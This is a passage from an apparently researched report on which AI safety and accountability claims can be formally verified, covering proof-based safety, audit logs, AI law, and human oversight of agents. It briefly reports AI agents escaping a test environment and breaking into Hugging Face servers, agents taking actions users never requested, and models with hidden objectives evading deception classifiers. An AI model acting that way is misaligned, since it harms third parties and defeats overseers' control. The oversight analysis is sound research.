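Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs, in case the model is wrong. If observations stop matching the model, a more cautious backup controller takes over. This is a sensible precaution for a machine that can slow down or stop, but it wouldn't help after someone had released a virus.

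Some of the disagreement is about how strong the guarantees are supposed to be. Dickson says that advocates expect to reduce failure rates to zero. Martinez Suñe correctly replies that the 2024 framework allows a specification to include an acceptable probability of harm. But a probability calculated from a model is no more reliable than the model, so this correction doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

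### Language and persuasion

The two sides disagree less about society than about biology. Dickson doubts that anyone will prove that a chatbot never misinforms people. Ammann agrees that chatbots are poorly suited to formal proof, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless averages over many people are enough.

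This concession is in tension with her claim that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs on the safe side, or specify that an AI doesn't exploit people's psychology.

A partial answer is to limit what the AI can say. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information beyond the solution itself, which leaves no room for persuasion or hidden messages.

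The refund company could do this for amounts, since its rules usually allow only one, but not for emails. If 1,024 wordings are all acceptable, the agent's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, and some wordings will be more persuasive than others. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work has solutions that anyone could prove correct and unique. Much of what people now use AI for, including writing and advice, doesn't have such solutions.

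Hatfield-Dodds raises a related problem with replacing general AI with verified tools. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, so companies would keep using it. A tool that only answers questions also becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and has a robot carry out each answer. Ammann sees the approach as suited to power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well, and doesn't claim that it covers everything.

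Everyone in this debate values verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write it, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson wants engineers to keep developing tools that verify code. Ammann argues that securing critical computer systems would be a major achievement even if nobody ever produced proofs about the physical world.

They disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models for biology and society, and whether AI will help in time. In the passage Ammann quotes, Dickson accepted that AI would probably improve at proving theorems but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. AI has since improved at proving theorems, as he expected. The proofs about Signal and the fuzz tests show how much less effort proof now takes, but both concern software, and the people involved started from existing standards, code or tests.

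### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The British research agency ARIA is investigating the limits of world models through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Ammann now directs the programme, having taken over from Dalrymple, who led the 2024 framework paper.

ARIA originally planned to show AI systems doing useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains, with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. The programme has since changed direction twice.

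In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme needed. The programme moved £18 million from this part to its software toolkit. *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

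In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The new plan is to build an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people review them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

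The results so far are mostly groundwork. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory projects as finished and others as still running. It described defining the modelling languages as an intended output. The most concrete work on a physical system concerns medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications, which it is now building and testing with companies. ARIA hasn't reported a finished toolkit, or a proof about the physical effects of any AI system in everyday use.

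ARIA said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not because an attempt to model the physical world had failed, and the programme has another year to run, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right. But the programme's next results will now mostly concern software, where the critics already expected proof to work. ARIA has invited some teams to build verified security components and others to attack them, which should at least show whether the proofs cover what attackers do.

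Power grids remain a possible later application. Engineers have good equations for how electricity flows through a grid, as they do for braking cars. To prove that an AI can run a grid safely, they would also need limits on what the weather, the equipment and millions of customers might do. Somebody would also have to decide how many blackouts a year are acceptable.

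## Which accountability and organisational requirements can a machine check?

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. For example, whoever decides how many blackouts a year are acceptable may later have to answer for that decision. The refund company has a smaller version of this in requirement 8, under which someone must answer for wrongful refunds and the firm must learn from them.

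Suppose a fraudster writes in a customer's name, attaches a forged invoice and gets the agent to pay him the 480 euros that the company owed her. Anyone who investigates the loss has five questions to answer:

1. Who did what?
2. Did everyone follow the stated rule?
3. Was it the right rule?
4. Who has to answer for the loss?
5. What happens as a result?

Software can largely establish who did what and whether they followed the rule. The log shows that the agent requested the payment and the payment software made it. The payment needed no approval because 480 euros is below the limit. Every check passes even though the customer still doesn't have her money. People have to decide whether the limit was too high, who owes her an explanation, and whether to pay her again or change how the agent handles invoices.

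### A log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed

The people with the most reason to alter a log often run the computer that stores it. A hash-chained log makes such changes visible. Each entry carries a checksum, a number calculated from the entry itself and the checksum before it. In a toy version for payments, each new checksum is the remainder after dividing

7 × (previous checksum) + (amount)

by 97, and the chain starts from 0.

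| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 euros | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 480 euros | 7 × 23 + 480 = 641 | 59 |
| 3 | 75 euros | 7 × 59 + 75 = 488 | 3 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to 180 euros to make the loss look smaller. Its checksum should now be 50, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the recorded 59 is wrong. If he replaces the 59 with 50, entry 3 no longer fits, because its checksum should now be 37. If he changes that checksum too, the whole log is consistent again, but if an outside auditor has kept a copy of the original last checksum, 3, it won't match the new one.

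It is easy to change an entry without changing the toy function's checksum. If he changes 480 to 577, the checksum is still 59. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same output.

The auditor's copy protects only the entries that existed when the auditor received it. If the company sends a checksum every hour, the employee has up to an hour to rewrite the latest entries. A chain also can't reveal payments that nobody logged. To find those, the company has to compare its log with a record it doesn't write, such as the bank's statement.

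### Separating duties

Companies have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it. This is easy to state as an invariant:

for every refund r above 500 euros that the software has paid, requester(r) ≠ approver(r)

The "pay" step compares the two names before it pays. The proof works as it did for P ⊆ A, provided nobody can change the names afterwards. Staff will sometimes need to correct a name, so the software should keep the original and record the correction as a new entry.

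But the software only compares accounts, so one employee with two accounts satisfies the invariant. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests without reviewing them also satisfy it.

Two checkers can also be separate and still make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one AI model writes and another checks. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer makes a certain kind of error on task x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two fail independently on any given task, an error gets through with average probability

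E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over tasks. The covariance is positive when both models tend to struggle with the same tasks. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard, each model fails on half of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each model then fails on 10% of tasks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that errors get through on 1% of tasks, but the true figure is 5%.

IEEE 1012, an established standard for independent checking, requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. An auditor can confirm much of this from contracts and ownership records. But Ghanem points out that two firms can meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model. Someone has to test both firms on known flaws to find out whether they make the same errors.

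### Applying the same rule to everyone

Some rules have to stay secret. If the refund company published how it selects refunds for a fraud check, fraudsters would avoid being selected. But because the rule is secret, a customer whose refund the company holds back may suspect that it invented the rule for her.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed a way to check such decisions without revealing the rule. They called the goal procedural regularity. It means that the company applies the same rule to everyone and didn't design the rule to disadvantage a particular person. For the fraud check, it would work like this:

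1. Before any refund requests arrive, the company publishes a checksum of its rule, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the rule from it.
2. With each decision, it issues a zero-knowledge proof that the rule behind the checksum gives this result for this customer's data. Such a proof convinces the reader that a statement is true but reveals nothing else.
3. The customer, or a regulator acting for her, runs a program that checks the proof.

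If the rule involves chance, the company also has to prove that it didn't pick the random numbers itself. The US visa lottery shows why this matters. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of a month-long entry period.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be unfair. For example, the company could send every customer with a foreign surname to the fraud check. A regulator could also demand proof that the rule does not use surnames, but someone would still have to decide which data to exclude, and a postcode may reveal much the same information.

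### Proving which model gave an answer

The refund company rents its language model from a supplier, who could quietly use a cheaper model for some requests. To rule this out, the supplier can publish a checksum of the model's weights W and attach to each answer y a zero-knowledge proof that

y = f_W(x)

where x is the request and f_W is the function that the model computes. The company can check the proof without seeing the weights.

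These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, thousands of times longer than the run itself, though checking the proof took only seconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the model's size, proving one run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its smallest version has little more than 100 million parameters.

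A less demanding option is a chip that signs a statement about which model it has loaded, but verifiers must then also trust the chip and its maker. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider some audits on such protected hardware feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but expect prohibitive overheads for models above 405 billion.

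An auditor with a copy of the model could instead rerun a random sample of the answers. If the supplier uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, a sample of 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between machines. This is probably the most practical method for the refund company, if the supplier will agree to it.

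### Blaming the right party

A log may show that something went wrong without showing whose fault it was. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, defined what a protocol needs in order to settle this. They imagine a judge, which can be a program, that reads the available evidence and names whoever broke the protocol. The judge has to meet two conditions, apart from a negligible or agreed chance of error:

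- Fairness. It never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- Completeness. Whenever the protocol's goal fails, it blames someone.

Either condition is trivial alone, because a judge that never blames anyone is fair and a judge that blames everyone is complete.

Suppose the company has paid a refund of 900 euros and the approver says she never approved it. If the approver's device sends approvals as plain messages, the payment software may report receiving one while the device reports sending none. A fair judge can conclude only that one of the two broke the protocol. If the device has to sign each approval with a secret key and the payment software has to store the signature, the judge can conclude from a missing signature that the payment software broke the protocol.

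Küsters and colleagues applied their definition to protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions. They found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice until they repaired it. So formal analysis is useful for this part of accountability, as it is for secrecy and authentication.

But "misbehaved" here means only that a party deviated from the protocol. No party deviated when the agent paid the fraudster 480 euros, so a fair judge would not blame anyone.

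One can also ask whether an agent acted as though it wanted a bad outcome. Cano Córdoba proposes an "intention quotient" for this:

(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Here p is the probability of the outcome given how the agent behaved, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities it could have brought about by behaving differently. If the agent could have kept the chance of a wrongful refund anywhere between 2% and 42%, and its behaviour led to a 12% chance, the quotient is 0.25. The calculation needs a model of what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Someone also has to decide what follows from a quotient of 0.25, since a company can be at fault for deploying a careless agent that intended nothing.

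### A verified score and a verified deadline

Two papers from 2026 show how a check on an organisation's procedures can be exact and still depend on judgement.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, rate how feasible each of 54 known attack techniques is against an AI system. An assessor scores the system's security measures, such as limits on how fast outsiders can send requests, from 0 for missing to 3 for strong. A fixed rule then turns these scores into a level from 0 to 3 for each technique, where 3 means that the attack is most feasible. The researchers used a solver to prove four properties for every possible combination of scores:

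- Every result lies between 0 and 3.
- Every combination of scores gives a result.
- If the conditions for several levels hold at once, the rule returns the highest.
- Strengthening a measure never makes an attack look more feasible.

The solver found no counterexample in any of 302 checks. The last property is particularly useful because without it, a company might improve its rating by weakening its security.

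The proofs don't verify the scores that go in. When two assessors independently scored 15 measures in two software projects, they agreed exactly in only 18 of 30 cases. For one project's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2. The other 11 disagreements were by a single level, which the researchers find reassuring. But the weakest essential measure largely determines the result, so a one-level disagreement about that measure can move the result by a whole level on a four-level scale.

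The second paper, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), proposes an online deliberation system in which a language model drafts joint statements for hundreds of participants. Anyone who thinks a clause misrepresents them can challenge it. A program checks the log to confirm that every challenge receives a response within a set time, with a target of four hours. This requirement is a safety property, like the stop button's deadline.

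In Zaghouani's worked example, 12 of 200 participants want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". A standard reply after three hours would meet the response deadline, so checking the deadline can't show whether the reply dealt with wheelchairs. Zaghouani therefore also recommends independent audits and surveys that ask participants whether anyone addressed the substance of their challenge. He has proposed this system but not yet tested it.

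### What the law asks for

AI laws often combine a checkable duty and a matter of judgement in one sentence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness but probably not a refund agent. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

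| Article 14 | What a machine can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| (1) People can effectively oversee the system | The system has an interface for overseers | Whether the oversight is effective |
| (2) Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks | A document assigns a measure to every listed risk | Whether the list is complete and the remaining risk acceptable |
| (3) Measures are commensurate with the risk, autonomy and context | Each planned measure is switched on | Whether the measures are commensurate |
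| (4)(a) Overseers understand the system and can spot anomalies | Alarms respond to test faults, and overseers have completed training | Whether they "properly understand" it |
| (4)(b) Overseers stay aware that people over-rely on machines | The interface displays a warning | Whether they stay aware |
| (4)(c) Overseers can "correctly interpret" the output | An explanation appears with every output | Whether their interpretation is correct |
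| (4)(d) Overseers can disregard or reverse the output | The override works in every state of the software | Whether they feel free to use it |
| (4)(e) Overseers can halt the system in a safe state | The system halts within a fixed time | Which state is safe |
| (5) Two people confirm a remote biometric identification | Two different accounts confirm it before anyone acts | Whether both people are competent and looked separately |

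Paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so even its checkable parts depend on someone deciding what is appropriate. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no threshold or test for interpreting an output correctly. An image highlighting the parts of the input that influenced the model might satisfy the clause, but it wouldn't show that the overseer had drawn the right conclusion.

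Article 55 has applied to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. SB 53, California's law on the same kind of model, took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Duty | What a machine can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | The tests ran on this version, and the results are on file | Whether the methods reflect "the state of the art" |
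| Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks | Each listed risk has an assessment and a mitigation | Whether the list is complete and the mitigations are enough |
| Article 55(1)(c): report serious incidents "without undue delay" | The time between the log entry and the report | Which incidents are serious and which delays undue |
| Article 55(1)(d): ensure adequate cybersecurity | Access controls on the weights work as specified | Whether they are adequate against likely attackers |
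| SB 53: publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Publication and review dates | Whether its risk thresholds are sensible and the company follows it in spirit |
| SB 53: publish a report with each new model | The report is on time and has every required part | Whether its summary of the risks is faithful |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The time between discovery and report | Whether an incident is critical, and when the company discovered it |
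| SB 53: make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Published figures match the test records | Whether a statement misleads, and whether the company made it in good faith |
| SB 53: don't retaliate against staff who report dangers | The anonymous reporting channel works | Whether a dismissal was retaliation |

Vague wording is sometimes appropriate. A two-second stop is sensible for refunds but not for the self-driving car on the railway crossing. Legislators who write "safe state" leave the details to people who know the system. Technical standards can later replace some of these words with numbers, which makes compliance easier to check, but a committee has to choose the numbers.

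### Comparing 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to see whether outsiders could verify the claims that each one relies on. For each instrument they compared two levels of access to a model:

- A is the access that the instrument's accepted evidence assumes.
- V is the access that independent evaluators can routinely get.

The scale runs from observing the model's outputs, through reading documents and seeing some of the model's internals, to full access and finally inspection by a state. An instrument is coded green if V ≥ A, amber if V falls short but a controlled access arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators don't yet have the necessary access at scale.

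Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red. Singapore's AI Verify was rated partly green because it mostly covers properties that outsiders can test, such as robustness to specified inputs. A UN resolution received no colour.

The coding involves a lot of judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access code, outputs plus documents, but Article 55 is rated amber and SB 53 red. The reason given for the red rating is that SB 53's risk reports are only meaningful if developers can show, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives. But the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, and it doesn't mention hidden objectives. Someone who read the law more literally could have rated it amber.

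There are other reasons to treat the colours with caution. The researchers checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. Their discussion counts four red rows, but their table has three. They write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. Their rule for V is based on the access that evaluators had in 2024 and 2025, which may be out of date. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it would let outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, verify its safety practices.

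Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative. They tested it by recoding the five most debatable amber rows and still found that no instrument was verifiable for all its claims. However, they kept the same reading of what the instruments imply, which is the most debatable part of the coding.

Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the colours, is the same as Santos-Grueiro's: tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective. They suggest also giving evaluators access to the model's internals. In one study, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Such results would be much better evidence than tests alone, though a developer could train a model to evade the classifier.

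### Why a legal person has to answer

The agent can't compensate the customer who lost 480 euros, because it owns nothing. The law generally assigns such debts to legal persons, meaning humans and organisations that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In the resulting 2024 case, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

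In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The agent could have its own fund or insurance, so victims might get paid faster. But a company would have to pay into the fund, and if its liability ended there, it would have less reason to prevent larger losses. The company also chose the agent, set the 500-euro limit and can change both, so it can do the most to prevent another fraud.

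Ghanem reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that write and test software. He would let machines do much of the checking but keep people accountable, because current governance rules don't let anyone delegate accountability. People would also keep authority over the specification and the power to halt the system as a last resort.

Software can check that every refund has a named owner, but not whether that owner has any power over the outcome. If the company names a junior employee who isn't allowed to change the refund limit, she can apologise to the customer but can't stop the same problem from happening again.

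### When a signature replaces the duty

Organisations usually check whether staff have carried out a duty by counting something. The refund company might require staff to sign a form saying "I have reviewed this request" for each large refund. A program can verify every signature. If managers then reward a 100% completion rate, staff can earn the reward by signing the forms without reviewing the requests.

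In an extreme example from American mortgage lending, an employee of GMAC Mortgage admitted in 2010 to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. In many of them he swore to personal knowledge of cases he hadn't read. At 160 working hours a month, he had less than a minute for each document. The signatures were genuine, so a signature checker would have accepted them all.

Checks on auditors' independence have a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by firms they have chosen. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Kroll and Huey's methods could prove that the assignment was random. Random assignment would remove an obvious conflict of interest and seems well worth doing, but it wouldn't show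 that an auditor had looked hard for problems.

A proxy does the least damage when nobody relies on it alone, so the company could keep the signed form and also have someone go through 20 signed requests a month with the people who signed them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

It is harder to check whether people are free to disagree than to check a signature. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for the investigation.

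ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says the three researchers committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it hasn't given specifics.

Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according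 to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

A complete, tamper-evident log could settle part of this by showing which files the researchers sent, to whom and when. A program might then compare those facts with a precisely written policy. The recipient also matters legally. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says Californian law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private outside groups. He adds that this doesn't settle whether the dismissals were right.

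The log couldn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if all three broke the policy, the company might have overlooked the same breach by someone who hadn't raised safety concerns. And if they didn't break it, the managers may still have believed they did.

The effect on other staff is even harder to find in a log, since the number of complaints can fall either when employees stop raising concerns or when the company fixes its problems.

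Requirement 7 raises the same difficulty at the refund company because an approver's freedom to refuse, like secrecy, depends on what would have happened otherwise as well as what did happen. Engineers can compare runs of a program because they have a model that generates them, but nobody has a model of what a manager would have done if an employee had behaved differently.

With enough staff, the company could at least compare the pay rises and departures of approvers who often refuse refunds with those of approvers who rarely do. A large difference would be a warning sign, though frequent refusers might differ in other ways. The OpenAI case involves only three people, too few for such a comparison.

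## How reliable is human judgement where proof runs out, and how can it be checked?

An approver who is free to refuse a refund may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, for decades. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

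To measure errors of commission, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's advice, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that this method separates automation bias from other mistakes.

The strength of automation bias depends on the task and the people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the answer. Laboratory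 results may therefore exaggerate the problem for people who care about the outcome.

Many policies assume that human oversight works. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He argued that such policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to show that its overseers can do the job before it adopts an algorithm. The refund company could hold itself to the same standard.

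### Experiments with AI agents

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which tested whether an automated check could replace manual approval in Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in the result. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

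The testers would also have added little to the automated check, which let 116 dangerous commands through. They refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people probably pay more attention to a plan than to a command that follows dozens of others.

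People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

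Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because later recruits all joined this group. Some approvals were reasonable, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was one of the seven actions and which nearly everyone allowed.

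People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their oversight has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes passed the visible checks despite a hidden defect. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A clearer display may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. In an earlier round, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that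 the agent had followed a reasonable process.

### What an overseer needs

Human oversight can add safety if the overseer has enough information, competence, time and authority to refuse.

People reviewing an agent's actions often lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains.

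The refund approver needs to see the invoice as well as the amount the agent read from it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, so it would be better still if she typed in the amount before the form showed the agent's figure. Ghanem makes a similar point about his formula for correlated errors: a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

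Competence made a large difference in the programming experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The company should therefore choose approvers who know invoices well, even if they have never used an AI agent.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code. But time pressure also came up in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how closely software practitioners oversee agents, based on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses. A target of 300 approvals a day would put the refund approver under the same pressure.

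Authority matters because a reviewer who is right can still be overruled. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that built its boosters advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues stress that people in several teams already knew about the weakness in the rubber seals that failed.

The company can test whether its approvers have what they need by planting refunds that it knows are wrong. The approval record alone isn't enough, because if one large refund in a hundred is wrong, an approver who accepts everything is right 99% of the time. If an approver catches 40 of 50 planted refunds, her true catch rate for refunds of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%.

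Planted errors might also keep approvers alert, but the effect may fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. They caught 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

### A safety case for the refund agent

Even if the company has proved its approval rule and knows that approvers catch about 80% of planted errors, it still has to decide whether to let the agent pay refunds. A safety case uses such results as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

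Lee and colleagues describe its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Formal methods are one of the seven kinds of evidence they list, which also include experiments, expert opinion and data from use.

A good safety case also records doubts. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, calls them defeaters. Each doubt stays in the case until someone answers it, changes the system or explicitly accepts the remaining risk.

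The refund company's top claim might be: "The agent is acceptably safe to pay refunds to our customers for the next six months, with our present staff." Two branches of the case could look like this:

| | Branch closed by proof | Branch closed by expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No refund above 500 euros goes out without a recorded human approval | Approvers refuse enough of the wrongful refunds that reach them |
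| Evidence | The proof of P ⊆ A, and the bank's confirmation that only the payment software can pay | 40 of 50 planted refunds caught, and a report by two outside fraud examiners |
| Argument | Every payment goes through software that preserves P ⊆ A | The examiners judge that the planted refunds resemble real fraud |
| Recorded doubt | Three refunds of 400 euros on one invoice escape the rule | Fraudsters may use tricks that the examiners haven't thought of |
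| Answer | The software now adds up all refunds on an order, and engineers have redone the proof | The company plants new kinds of fraud as it discovers them, and the finance director accepts the remaining risk |
| Where judgement enters | Setting the limit, defining "approved", matching the model to the software, and keeping approvals in human hands | Choosing the examples, and deciding whether 80% is enough |

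Both branches could be true while the top claim is false. The forged invoice for 480 euros never reaches an approver, so neither branch covers it. The doubt is therefore about the argument that joins the branches. The company could address it with a daily cap on small refunds, but someone would have to decide how much the company can afford to lose.

The company might also argue that the agent makes no more mistakes than the staff who used to handle refunds. Lee and colleagues note that safety cases for AI often rely on such comparisons, because there is no settled standard of correct behaviour and nobody certified the older system. If the staff wrongly paid one refund in 50 and nobody noticed, an agent with the same error rate would pass the comparison.

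### Proof in aircraft certification

Aviation already has rules for combining proof with judgement. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept for airliner software, sets objectives according to how much harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft must meet 71 of them.

The DO-333 supplement explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of these objectives, including some they would otherwise meet by testing. They have to justify that the method is sound, and state and justify their assumptions. They still run tests on the real hardware. For the A380, Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs.

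People still approve the requirements. Engineers have to judge whether the software's requirements match what the aircraft needs, and a separate safety assessment covers what happens if they don't.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show how much depends on judging whether requirements are safe. Software meant to push the nose down in certain conditions did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it act repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor, which was wrong in both crashes. A proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded without exposing this flaw.

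Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing had pointed regulators to the good record of a similar system on a military tanker. In safety-case terms, the evidence may have been accurate, but the argument that it applied to the MAX was bad because the two systems differed in important ways.

### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot pipe.

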